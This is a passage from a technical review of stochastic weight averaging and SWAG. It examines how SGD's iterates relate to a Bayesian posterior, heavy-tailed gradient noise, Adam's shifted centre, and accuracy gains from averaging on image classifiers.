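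Theorists often assume the correspondence anyway. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD with small steps and suitable noise as sampling from a tempered posterior whose temperature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size. *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) equates the posterior with the result of Langevin dynamics, but acknowledges that the minibatch noise of ordinary SGD has more structure than Langevin noise.

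Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably doesn't sample from the posterior. Even an algorithm designed to do so, such as Langevin dynamics, would take unrealistically long to move between distant regions. Within one region, SGD's noise is stronger in steep directions, which gives the distribution the wrong shape, as in the two-direction example above.

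The mismatch is even clearer when a network fits its data perfectly. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) analysed networks made only of matrix multiplications, trained to reproduce a target matrix. Under simplifying assumptions about the weights, they derived the stationary distribution of each component the network learns. Without label noise, the gradient noise vanishes at the solution and the distribution collapses to a point, whereas the posterior for a finite data set would still have some width if the model assumed noisy observations. With label noise, the stationary distribution is approximately Gaussian. Their simulations showed both behaviours.

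The best argument that SGD's distribution matches a Bayesian posterior concerns which solutions SGD reaches, rather than how it moves around one of them. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) argue that SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior that also reflects how easily SGD can reach each region. They trained many identical small networks to separate two crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share of the solutions with its share of samples from Langevin dynamics. SGD's solutions fell in one cluster more often than the Langevin samples did. After tempering, the shares almost agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

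This evidence is encouraging but limited. Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the tempering scale by checking how well the theory fitted SGD's results, and they compared only cluster shares in a very small problem. Langevin dynamics itself only approximates the posterior.

Scherlis and Belrose also find a weaker version plausible, in which the chance that training ends in a low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior probability. They estimated such probabilities for image classifiers with 3.4 million weights. A network trained to generalize badly occupied a smaller region than a normal one, as this view predicts. However, they didn't measure how often SGD reaches each region.

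These positions are compatible, because training many networks from different starting points can sample regions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability, even if each run's distribution within its own region doesn't match the posterior. But a uniform average of one run's iterates depends on the distribution within a region, where the match to the posterior is weakest.

An approximate posterior can still improve predictions. Jordahn and colleagues tested SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to SGD's checkpoints, on image, text and molecular data. They trained each model 30 times and ranked five methods by the probability each assigned to test data (1 is best). For single networks, SWAG's average rank was 1.4, against 3.5 for the plain SWA average and 4.6 for the original network. In ensembles of 20 networks, the order reversed, with ordinary networks averaging 2.2, SWA 2.6 and SWAG 3.1.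 They chose SWAG's learning rate by its validation performance, so these results measure how useful the Gaussian is for prediction, not how closely it matches the posterior.

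## Which of the assumptions fail in neural networks?

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) introduced SWAG in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They also tested the four assumptions of Mandt and colleagues and concluded that the assumptions do not hold for deep networks. SWAG's good predictions therefore don't show that the theory behind it describes these networks. Most violations of the assumptions change the shape or width of the cloud of iterates, a few move its mean, and fewer still make averaging ineffective.

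### The test that came with SWAG

SWAG collects checkpoints as SWA does and uses their uniform average as the mean of a Gaussian. Half of the covariance comes from the variance of each weight on its own, and the other half from the deviations of the last K checkpoints from their running average. With K = 20, SWAG needs memory for 22 extra copies of the weights, far less than a full covariance matrix would need.

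Maddox and colleagues computed the learning rate that should bring SGD closest to the posterior, ε* = 2SD/(N Tr C), for two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164. It came out between about 1 and 4, but people usually train such networks at 0.1 or 0.01. According to Maddox and colleagues, this is because D counts every weight, although the noise reaches only some directions. This failure affects how well SGD matches the posterior, but not where the mean lies.

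The assumption of constant noise held better. Tr C changed a lot early in training but was nearly constant late in training with a constant learning rate. As Maddox and colleagues point out, the trace is only a sum, so the noise in individual directions could still have changed.

The assumption about the loss was the least accurate. At the end of PreResNet-164's training, the Hessian's eigenvalues ranged from −272 to 3,580. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards in some direction, so the weights were not at a minimum. The largest eigenvalue is also a problem if it is the curvature of the average training loss, because SGD with the momentum used in training (a damping of 0.1) is then stable on a quadratic loss only at learning rates below about 0.001. At 0.01, the weights would have to move to a region with less curvature.

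Maddox and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss formed a fairly regular bowl in the few directions along which the checkpoints varied most. It rose smoothly on both sides of the average, and SWAG's variance was larger in directions where the bowl was wider. These results are evidence about the shape of the loss and don't test whether the iterates are Gaussian. They also cover only a tiny part of the weight space, and Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in a randomly chosen direction.

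### Is the gradient noise heavy-tailed?

*A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban, 2019) found highly non-Gaussian gradient noise in fully connected and convolutional networks on all three image data sets it studied. The paper modelled the noise with α-stable distributions, where α is called the tail index. A Gaussian has α = 2. Distributions with smaller α have heavier tails, in which the probability of a value larger than t falls off as t^(−α), and their variance is infinite. Larger minibatches hardly changed the estimates of α, although averaging over more examples should make noise with finite variance more Gaussian.

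Infinite variance would weaken averaging, because a few extreme values would dominate the sum. The largest of T independent draws with tail index α is typically of order T^(1/α), so dividing by T leaves an error of order T^(1/α − 1) in the average.

| Tail index α | Error of the average | Reduction from a window 1,000 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 (finite variance) | T^(−1/2) | 32-fold |
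| 1.5 | T^(−1/3) | 10-fold |
| 1.2 | T^(−1/6) | 3-fold |
| 1 | constant | none |

At α = 1, the average of a thousand draws is as widely scattered as a single draw, and it has no mean to converge to. When α is above 1, the mean exists and the average still converges to it, but more slowly. Li and colleagues proved, working directly with the discrete steps, that this also holds for SGD's correlated iterates when the loss is strongly convex and the learning rate is small enough. If the gradients have finite moments up to some order p between 1 and 2, the error of the average after T steps is at most of order T^(1/p − 1).

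However, the gradient noise can't literally have infinite variance when the training set is finite, because at any given weights there are only finitely many possible minibatch gradients. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, also argue that the earlier evidence measured something other than this noise. They froze the weights of a small convolutional network (LeNet), computed 5,000 minibatch gradients and arranged them in a table with one row per weight and one column per minibatch. The noise is how the gradient of one weight differs between minibatches, so only a row shows it, while a column shows how gradients differ between weights.

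With minibatches of 100 examples, the columns looked heavy-tailed and the rows mostly did not:

| | Consistent with a power law | Consistent with a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, one minibatch | 61–82% of minibatches | at most 0.3% |
| One weight, all minibatches | less than 0.1% of weights | 57–67% of weights |

Pooling explains the difference. If each weight has Gaussian noise but the size of that noise varies enormously between weights, a histogram that pools the noise from all the weights has heavy tails, even though each weight's noise has finite variance.

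The rows are not perfectly Gaussian either. If they were, about 95% of weights would pass the test at the significance level Xie and colleagues used, but the actual share was well below that even with minibatches of 1,000. This hardly matters for averaging, which needs only finite variance, or for the shape of the distribution around the minimum at small learning rates.

### Heavy tails from ordinary noise

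Iterates can have infinite variance even when the gradient noise at any fixed weights does not. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, proved this for linear regression. With one weight, an input a and a residual r, a step on a single example is

x(t+1) = (1 − εa²) x(t) + εar.

The factor in front of x(t) is random. An unusually large input makes 1 − εa² less than −1, so that the step throws the weight farther away than it was. Several such inputs in a row multiply the displacement again and again. If a is standard normal, the average squared factor is

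1 − 2ε + 3ε²,

which exceeds 1 when ε is above 2/3. The weight still has a stationary distribution just above that rate, but with infinite variance. The correction factor (2 − ε)/(2 − 3ε) for the variance of averaged iterates, found earlier for this regression, grows without bound as ε approaches the same value.

With D weights and independent normal inputs of variance σ², the variance becomes infinite at

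ε = 2S / (σ²(D + S + 1)).

The curvature is σ² in every direction, so the usual stability limit is 2/σ². With 100 weights and minibatches of one example, the variance becomes infinite at a learning rate of about a hundredth of that limit, because one example has a curvature of about 100σ² along its own input vector. With minibatches of 20 examples, the threshold is a sixth of the limit. The tail index falls as the learning rate, the curvature or the number of weights rises, and increases with the minibatch size.

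When the tail index α is between 1 and 2, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that the error of the average follows an α-stable distribution and shrinks as T^(1/α − 1). The mean stays at the minimum because the loss is quadratic and the minibatches are unbiased. In simulations with 100 weights, some combinations of a high learning rate and a small minibatch gave a tail index below 1, for which no mean exists.

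Xie and colleagues kept the weights fixed during their measurements, so their results don't rule out this mechanism, which requires the weights to move. But the evidence for it in networks is weak. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues estimated tail indices by treating all the weights in a layer as independent draws from one distribution. Weights with different variances would look heavy-tailed in that analysis even if each one were Gaussian.

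A finite training set also limits the effect. With one weight, if every minibatch has positive curvature below 2/ε, each step shrinks the displacement and then adds a bounded amount to it, so the iterates stay within a bounded interval and have finite variance.

### Directions without noise

The noise covariance C is the average, over N examples, of the outer product of each example's gradient deviation with itself. These deviations sum to zero, so the rank of C is at most N − 1. The LeNet that Xie and colleagues trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 has 62,006 weights, so at any given point there is no noise in at least 12,007 independent directions. *Stochastic Differential Equations models for Least-Squares Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) treats this degeneracy as a property that a continuous-time model of SGD on a finite data set must reproduce.

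In linear regression, the directions without noise also have no curvature. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so SGD never changes the weights in directions perpendicular to all the inputs. The stationary distribution therefore depends on the starting weights, but its centre is always a minimum, and averaging works as usual in the remaining directions.

Even among directions that have noise, its strength varies greatly. Xie and colleagues found that in LeNet the k-th largest eigenvalue of the noise covariance falls off roughly as k^(−1.3), so the thousandth is about 0.01% of the first. The largest eigenvalues sometimes differed from the Hessian's by more than a factor of ten. So the approximation C = A, which predicts equal spread in all directions, can be badly wrong in the steepest ones.

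If C and A don't have the same axes, the iterates circulate around the minimum as well as moving back and forth. *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (Feng and Tu, 2020) credits Chaudhari and Soatto with first pointing out that uneven, position-dependent noise keeps SGD out of thermal equilibrium. The places SGD visits most may therefore not be those with the lowest loss. On a quadratic loss, though, circulation doesn't move the mean, which depends only on the gradients averaging to zero.

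When the noise vanishes at the minimum, averaging can make the result worse. If a regression fits every example exactly, the residual r is zero and each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − εa². At a small enough learning rate, the last iterate converges to the minimum, so there is no noise for averaging to remove, and the average still contains the early iterates. With ελ = 0.1, the average of the first 1,000 iterates keeps about 1% of the starting displacement, while the last iterate keeps practically none.

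Classifiers rarely reach the point where gradient noise vanishes. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) reports measurable gradient noise in a LeNet trained to 100% accuracy on its training data. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in answers that are already correct, so the gradients never quite reach zero.

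### Sampling without replacement

Most people shuffle the training set and go through it once per epoch, so their minibatches aren't independent. If the weights hardly move during an epoch, the minibatch gradients average to the full gradient, so the noise over the epoch sums to zero. If the noise in one minibatch pushes the weights to the right, the noise in later ones is more likely to push them to the left. Kühn and Rosenow calculate that, with M minibatches per epoch, the noise in any two of them has a correlation of −1/(M − 1).

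Each correlation is tiny, but in flat directions the weights accumulate noise for longer than an epoch, and much of it cancels. The dividing line is at a curvature of

λ_cross = 3μ/(εM),

where μ is the damping of the momentum. In steeper directions the variance is the usual one. In flatter directions it is smaller by a factor of about λ/λ_cross.

To test this, Kühn and Rosenow trained a LeNet at a fixed learning rate of 0.0007 for 20 epochs of 1,000 minibatches. These settings put λ_cross at about 0.43. They tracked the weights along the 5,000 directions of highest curvature, out of about 137,000. In directions with curvature below λ_cross, the variance of the weights grew almost in proportion to the curvature, with a fitted exponent of 1.08 where the theory gives 1. The noise in the loss was 62% lower than if the variance had been the same in all directions. They got similar results with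 a ResNet.

Feng and Tu had already found a smaller variance in flatter directions, which is the opposite of what constant noise would produce. They analysed 2,500 weights of a small network trained on handwritten digits and attributed the effect to weaker noise where the loss is flatter. Their theory predicts that the variance is inversely proportional to the square of the valley's width, but they measured roughly an inverse fourth power. Kühn and Rosenow trace part of the discrepancy to Feng and Tu's use of directions from a principal component analysis of the weights' path during training, which distorts the result when the path is short.

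The same caution applies to their finding that 35 directions contain more than 90% of the variance after excluding the largest. A long random walk with equal noise in thousands of directions would give a similar number. The variance of its k-th principal component falls as 1/k², so components 2 to 35 hold about 96% of what remains after the first.

Maddox and colleagues, by contrast, found more variance in flatter directions. The length of the measurement window may explain the difference. Their SWAG checkpoints covered more than 100 epochs, and Kühn and Rosenow warn that over windows longer than 20 epochs, slow movement of the weights can raise the variance in flat directions above what they predict.

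Sampling without replacement usually makes the average more accurate. On a quadratic loss, the average's error depends only on the average noise and the weights at the two ends of the window. If the window covers whole epochs and the noise doesn't depend on the weights, the noise averages to zero, and the error shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T. In the steep direction of the earlier example (λ = 1, ε = 0.1), a 1,900-step window would have an error variance about 180 times smaller than with independent minibatches.

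This cancellation doesn't contradict Polyak and Juditsky's bound, because it depends on the training set being finite. It improves only the estimate of the training minimum. Random changes to the images in each epoch would weaken it. If examples differ in curvature, the noise depends on the weights and doesn't cancel completely. The current weights then also carry some information about which examples are still to come, and this can shift the mean slightly.

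### Continuous time and large steps

The usual justification for treating SGD as a continuous process is that the process is a weak approximation of SGD. In *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), a continuous process approximates SGD to order k if, for every function of the weights that grows no faster than a polynomial, the function's averages under the process and under SGD differ by at most a constant times ε^k. This bound must hold throughout a run of T/ε steps, for a fixed T. According to *On uniform-in-time diffusion approximation for stochastic gradient descent* (2022), such approximations exist on any finite time interval if the gradients have bounded derivatives.

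This guarantee may not cover the stationary distribution, which describes SGD after an unlimited time, because the constant in the bound may grow with T. First-order accuracy also barely constrains the noise term. The variance of that term in the continuous equation is proportional to ε, so deleting it changes averages only by order ε, which first-order accuracy allows. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* accordingly describes gradient descent without noise as the simplest valid model in this setting. Justifying the width of the cloud requires second-order accuracy or a direct proof like Keslin and Wu's for strongly convex losses.

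On a quadratic loss we can avoid the approximation altogether and use the exact formulas for discrete steps. They give a surprising result near the stability limit of ελ = 2:

| ελ | Variance of the iterates, relative to the small-step formula | Independent draws equivalent to 1,000 iterates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 53 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1.9 | 20 | 19,000 |

At ελ = 1.9, successive errors mostly have opposite signs and cancel in the average. So a long average is as accurate as one at any other stable learning rate, even though the individual iterates vary widely.

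When the loss isn't quadratic, large steps can move the mean even though they don't make the average noisier. The shift of the mean is proportional to the variance of the iterates, so it too becomes about 20 times as large as the small-step formula gives. The iterates also spread further, into regions where the curvature is different.

### Flat directions

In a direction with zero curvature, nothing pulls the weights back. If the noise acts along that direction, the weights follow a random walk. Their variance after t steps is ε²ct/S, which grows without limit, so there is no stationary distribution. The average over T steps also drifts. Its variance is about a third of the last iterate's, so it grows with T. If the valley is straight, this drift doesn't raise the loss, because every point along the valley floor has the same loss.

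Valleys in networks are often curved. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and train it to return an input of 1 when the labels have noise r around 1. The average loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² plus a constant, so every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 is a minimum. With e for the error w₁w₂ − 1 − r, a step of SGD is

w₁ → w₁ − εe w₂ and w₂ → w₂ − εe w₁.

Squaring and subtracting shows that each step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by 1 − ε²e². The noise barely moves the weights along the valley in any one step, but over many steps it moves them towards the point where they are equal, which is also the flattest minimum.

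With ε = 0.01 and a label noise variance of 1, the difference between the squares halves about every 7,000 steps. Suppose SGD drifts from (2, ½) to (1, 1). The point halfway between them is (1.5, 0.75), whose product is 1.125 instead of 1. Its excess loss is 0.008, about as much as noise adds to a typical single iterate. Averaging across the drift would therefore replace the noise with an error of similar size. A shorter averaging window would avoid most of that error.

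Measurements on real networks also show that the weights keep moving. Kühn and Rosenow found that the weights of their LeNet moved at a nearly constant velocity for 20 epochs while the loss looked stable. They had to subtract this drift before the variances matched their theory. Feng and Tu saw a steady drift along one direction in which the cross-entropy loss changes exponentially, so the loss keeps falling and its gradient never quite vanishes. Kühn and Rosenow also write that Kunin and colleagues predicted and confirmed equal fluctuations in all directions, but without accounting for the flat directions.

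The lack of a stationary distribution is the most serious failure of the Gaussian picture for weight averaging, because it leaves the average no fixed point to converge to. Averaging can still reduce the noise in steep directions, where the iterates settle quickly around a slowly moving centre.

### Adam, Muon and the sign of the gradient

Many people don't train networks with plain SGD. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. Muon takes a layer's averaged gradient, written as a matrix, and sets all its singular values to about 1. Both apply a nonlinear function to a noisy gradient, which undermines the argument used to locate the mean of SGD's weights.

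For SGD, stationarity implies that the gradients average to zero. If the update is instead ε times some function φ of the minibatch gradient ĝ, stationarity implies that φ(ĝ) averages to zero, but the gradient itself does not have to.

The simplest case is φ(ĝ) = sign(ĝ), which moves each weight up or down by ε. (For a single weight, Muon's operation also reduces to the sign.) These steps balance when positive and negative gradients are equally frequent, so for small ε the weight settles where the median minibatch gradient is zero. SGD on a quadratic loss instead settles where the mean gradient is zero.

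For example, let each example have the loss ½(θ − z)², where z follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that most values are small and a few are large. The minimum is at θ = 1. Sign-based SGD settles at the median of the minibatch averages:

| Minibatch size | Centre of sign-based SGD | Distance from the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| 10 | 0.967 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

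Neither a longer average nor a lower learning rate removes this distance, even though the loss is exactly quadratic. A larger minibatch size S reduces it roughly in proportion to 1/S, because averaging over more examples makes the noise more symmetric. If the noise is already symmetric, the median equals the mean and the distance is zero.

*Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) proves a corresponding result for Adam on quadratic losses ‖θ − X‖², where the data X take one of two values. If the learning rate falls to zero suitably slowly, Adam converges to the minimum for every minibatch size if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed. Because the learning rate falls to zero, steps that stay too large can't explain the failure to converge when the data are asymmetric.

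The reason is that each gradient also enters its own denominator. A rare large gradient raises the running average of squares and so gets less weight than it should. The effect depends on β₂, the fraction of the old average that Adam keeps at each step. When β₂ is close to 1, one gradient barely changes the denominator, and Adam behaves more like SGD with a fixed preconditioner, which leaves the minimum where it is. Expanding the denominator to first order gives a shift of at most about

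(1 − β₂) × skewness × √c / (2Sλ),

where the skewness measures the asymmetry of a single example's gradient. This agrees with the error bound of Dereich and colleagues for strongly convex losses, in which the part that doesn't vanish with the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/S and, for large enough minibatches, to 1 − β₂.

In the exponential example, with minibatches of one and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's centre is only about 0.001 from the minimum. With β₂ = 0.95, another common setting, the distance is roughly 0.03.

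A nonlinear update can also help by limiting the effect of extreme gradients. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues replaced SGD with RMSProp, which scales gradients much as Adam does but without momentum, most of the estimated tail indices in their simulated regression rose to around 2. However, this scaling can also move the centre of the distribution.

The shift matters more when the average is more precise. In the exponential example with minibatches of 1,000, the shift of sign-based SGD equals the random error of the average after about 14,000 steps, which is a realistic averaging window. For Adam with β₂ = 0.999, this takes about a billion steps.

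## What did uniform averaging do in image classifiers?

The first tests of SWA, in 2018, trained image classifiers with SGD instead of Adam, so a nonlinear update could not have moved the centre of the iterates. They mostly used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are small by today's standards. Later experiments confirmed some of the gains but changed the explanation for them.

### The procedure

Izmailov and colleagues proceed as follows:

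1. Train a network conventionally, for all or about three quarters of its usual number of epochs.
2. Continue from those weights with a learning rate that is either constant or cyclical. In each cycle, the rate falls linearly from a high value to a low one and then jumps straight back.
3. Save a checkpoint after every epoch if the rate is constant, or at the lowest rate of each cycle.
4. Average the checkpoints with equal weights, counting the starting weights as the first checkpoint.
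5. If the network uses batch normalization, run the training data through the averaged network to recompute its statistics.

SGD explores more widely with a constant learning rate, but a cyclical rate gives better individual checkpoints because SGD has time to settle before each one. *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018) describes a variant that averages several checkpoints per cycle. The additional checkpoints have larger errors, but the average improves faster and its performance varies less.

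The last step is necessary because batch normalization subtracts the mean of each internal signal and divides by its standard deviation. During training, it computes both from the current minibatch, and the network stores running estimates for later use. These estimates describe signals produced by the individual checkpoints, and no data have yet passed through the averaged weights.

Averaging the variance estimates stored with the checkpoints doesn't give the variance at the average weights. Suppose a signal is an input of variance 1 multiplied by one weight, which is 0.5 in one checkpoint and 1.5 in another. The signal's variance is 0.25 in the first and 2.25 in the second, so the average estimate is 1.25. At the average weight of 1, the variance is only 1. The averaged estimate is too large because the weight differs between checkpoints.

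This error can ruin an average. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, studied averages that give recent weights more influence than old ones. On CIFAR-100, the averages with the longest windows failed when they used running estimates of the statistics, but recovered full accuracy once the statistics were correct.

### Training at a fixed learning rate

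The experiment closest to the theory is the 300-epoch run from random weights mentioned earlier. Izmailov and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers, on CIFAR-100 at a fixed learning rate of 0.05 and averaged the weights of the checkpoints from epoch 140 onwards. Individual checkpoints stayed near 65% test accuracy, while the network with the averaged weights reached 81.7%. Ordinary training with a falling learning rate reached 80.8% in 200 epochs.

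Most of the checkpoints' error therefore came from scatter around a much better point, and averaging removed that scatter. This strongly supports averaging at a fixed learning rate, but it gives little evidence about whether the distribution is Gaussian or centred on the minimum of the training loss.

Over 300 epochs in total, starting SWA from a conventionally trained network gave 82.15% accuracy, more than using a fixed rate from the start. Izmailov and colleagues recommend the conventional start because it makes SWA converge faster and more stably.

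### How large were the gains?

The main CIFAR results are below. They give test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Network | Ordinary training | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, 50% more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | |
| VGG-16 | 72.55 ± 0.10 | 73.91 ± 0.12 | 74.27 ± 0.25 |
| PreResNet-164 | 78.49 ± 0.36 | 79.77 ± 0.17 | 80.35 ± 0.16 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 80.82 ± 0.23 | 81.46 ± 0.23 | 82.15 ± 0.27 |
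| PyramidNet-272 | 83.41 ± 0.21 | – | 84.16 ± 0.15 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | |
| VGG-16 | 93.25 ± 0.16 | 93.59 ± 0.16 | 93.64 ± 0.18 |
| PreResNet-164 | 95.28 ± 0.10 | 95.56 ± 0.11 | 95.83 ± 0.03 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 96.18 ± 0.11 | 96.45 ± 0.11 | 96.79 ± 0.05 |
| Shake-Shake-2x64d | 96.93 ± 0.10 | – | 97.12 ± 0.06 |

With the same number of epochs, SWA gained 0.6 to 1.4 points on CIFAR-100 and about 0.3 on CIFAR-10. These gains are much smaller than the 17 points in the fixed-rate run because the baseline here is a network whose learning rate has already fallen, which removes most of the noise without averaging.

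On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Izmailov and colleagues ran SWA for ten epochs from downloaded, fully trained networks. Accuracy rose from 76.15% to 76.97 ± 0.05% for ResNet-50, from 78.31% to 78.94 ± 0.07% for ResNet-152 and from 77.65% to 78.44 ± 0.06% for DenseNet-161. They didn't compare this with ten more epochs of ordinary training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training. The CIFAR comparisons don't have this problem when both methods trained for the same length of time.

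### Later replications

Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, tested SWA on 42 tasks, including language and graph problems. Like Morales-Brotons and colleagues, they chose settings using held-out data. The table shows the change in accuracy from averaging, in percentage points. The figures for Izmailov and colleagues come from their 50%-longer runs.

| Network and data | Izmailov and colleagues | Kaddour and colleagues | Morales-Brotons and colleagues |
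|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | +1.33 | +1.62 | +1.64 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | +1.72 | – | +0.46 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | +0.61 | −0.05 | – |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | – | – | +2.08 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | – | −0.12 | – |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | – | −0.04 | – |

The gain for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 is well established, but the other results don't show it for every network or data set. The vision transformers started from pretrained weights and were already very accurate, so their results may be due to fine-tuning as much as to the type of network.

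Kaddour and colleagues also changed the procedure by averaging checkpoints from an ordinary run while its learning rate was falling. In a separate test with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, they held the rate at 0.05 for the last quarter of training, as the original method suggests. The resulting average was 0.66 points less accurate than the average from the ordinary run. Averaging the ordinary run had gained only 0.13 points, so the constant-rate average was about half a point below ordinary training without averaging. A high constant rate brings SGD closer to the theory's assumptions, but it isn't always the best choice in practice.

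In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?*, Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping (2025) tested rolling uniform averages and exponential ones on seven tasks with heavily tuned baselines, including a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Across the tasks, averaged weights reached a target score in a mean of 78% of the usual steps, but the best final scores were only slightly higher. A window of about 1% of the training run worked well, far shorter than the quarter or more that Izmailov and colleagues averaged. They conclude that averaging can stand in for a shorter decay of the learning rate but can't fully replace decay.

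### Is the average at the minimum of the training loss?

For PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, ordinary SGD ended with slightly lower training loss than SWA, although SWA was more accurate on test images. (The text of Izmailov and colleagues' paper puts SGD's test error 1.5% lower. This must be a slip, because their results table has SWA ahead by 1.3 to 1.9 points.)

They then evaluated PreResNet-164 and VGG-16 networks along the straight line through the SWA and SGD solutions. No barrier separates the two solutions, so both lie in the same basin. The SWA solution is in a wide, flat part of it, while the SGD solution is near the edge, where the training loss starts to rise steeply. The test error curve is shifted sideways from the training loss curve, and the point with the lowest training loss is far from the point with the lowest test error. Some of this shift could arise because one curve shows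 loss and the other classification error.

The average can't be the basin's minimum, because another point in the same basin has lower training loss. It may still be close to the stationary mean, which lies on the flatter side of the minimum when the loss is asymmetric. Averaging a finite set of checkpoints leaves some noise, and older checkpoints make the average lag behind the centre if the centre is still moving. Either effect could also raise the training loss, and these measurements don't separate the effects of asymmetry, noise and lag.

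Lower training loss can even reduce test accuracy. Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which about 40% of the labels are wrong. They tracked an exponential average of the weights as the learning rate fell towards zero. The average's test accuracy peaked at 65.2% at epoch 100, when the rate was still about 0.4, and then dropped to 55.5%. By the end of training, the network had memorized all the wrong labels. The researchers ran further tests and attributed this to the falling rate, not to the additional epochs. The average was useful here because it reduced noise before SGD got close to the training minimum.

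The same experiments help explain an earlier disagreement. Izmailov and colleagues had found that an exponential average did no better than ordinary SGD at the end of training. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found it about as good as SWA, but they stopped training before three quarters of the planned epochs. Once the learning rate is close to zero, the weights hardly move, so any average of recent weights is nearly the same as the last iterate.

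### Does flatness explain the improvement?

Izmailov and colleagues attributed the better test accuracy to the flatter region, where a shift between the training and test loss surfaces does less harm. They also measured training loss and test error along ten random directions from each solution, and both rose more slowly around the SWA solution.

Kaddour and colleagues measured the largest curvature directly. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it was 673 at the ordinary solution and 265 at the SWA solution, which fits the explanation. For a graph network that summarizes computer code, it was 16.65 at the ordinary solution and 16.79 at the SWA solution, yet SWA still raised the test score by 0.83 points. So averaging can improve test performance without reducing the largest curvature.

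Curvature is also a questionable measure. If batch normalization follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by ten leaves the network's predictions essentially unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to those weights by a hundred. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (November 2026) describes the link between flatness and generalization as "subtle" and as a heuristic.

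Huang, Flinth and Gerken (2026) note in *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* that an earlier re-examination attributed SWA's benefit mainly to reduced variance rather than flatter minima. The re-examination also found that the benefit depends heavily on how well SGD has converged before averaging begins.

### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

Weight averaging may also help because it approximates an ensemble, whether or not the checkpoints surround a minimum. An ensemble averages the *predictions* of several networks, which often makes them more accurate. Izmailov and colleagues argue that averaging the *weights* of similar networks gives almost the same predictions, but only one network has to be run.

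Let f(θ) be the probability that a network assigns to some class for a given image. Let θ̄ be the average of the checkpoints θᵢ, and write Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ̄. Expanding around the average gives

f(θᵢ) ≈ f(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄)ᵀΔᵢ + ½ΔᵢᵀFΔᵢ,

where F is the matrix of second derivatives of f at θ̄. The deviations Δᵢ sum to zero, so averaging over the checkpoints removes the middle term:

average prediction − prediction of the average ≈ ½ tr(FV),

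with V the covariance of the checkpoints. Two individual checkpoints, by contrast, already differ in the first-order term. If we halve all the distances between checkpoints, the differences between their predictions halve, but the gap between the ensemble and the weight average falls to a quarter.

The ensemble's cross-entropy loss can't exceed the average loss of its members, because −log p is a convex function of the probability p. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class, their average loss is 0.40, while the loss at the averaged probability of 0.7 is 0.36. A weight average whose predictions are close to the ensemble's gets most of this reduction in loss.

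Izmailov and colleagues tested how closely a weight average approximates an ensemble, using a PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. They collected nearby networks over 20 epochs with Fast Geometric Ensembling, which cycles the learning rate rapidly. The weight average and the ensemble gave the same label to 95.26% of test images, while consecutive networks agreed on at most 87.33%. The average distance between predicted probabilities was 0.079 for the weight average and the ensemble, and 0.126 for consecutive networks.

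This comparison makes the approximation look better than it is, because the distance between two networks includes noise from both, whereas the ensemble has little noise. If the networks' predictions vary independently around a common mean, a single network is about 0.126/√2 ≈ 0.09 from the ensemble, and the weight average is only slightly closer. A single network would be farther away if consecutive networks resemble each other more than distant ones, which they may, but the paper doesn't give the distance from a single network to the ensemble.

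The accuracies are better evidence. With the same number of training epochs, SWA reached 79.77% with the PreResNet on CIFAR-100, against 79.84% for an ensemble of 6 to 12 networks. With the Wide ResNet, SWA reached 81.46% and the ensemble 82.27%. On CIFAR-10, SWA was slightly more accurate than the ensembles for all three networks tested.

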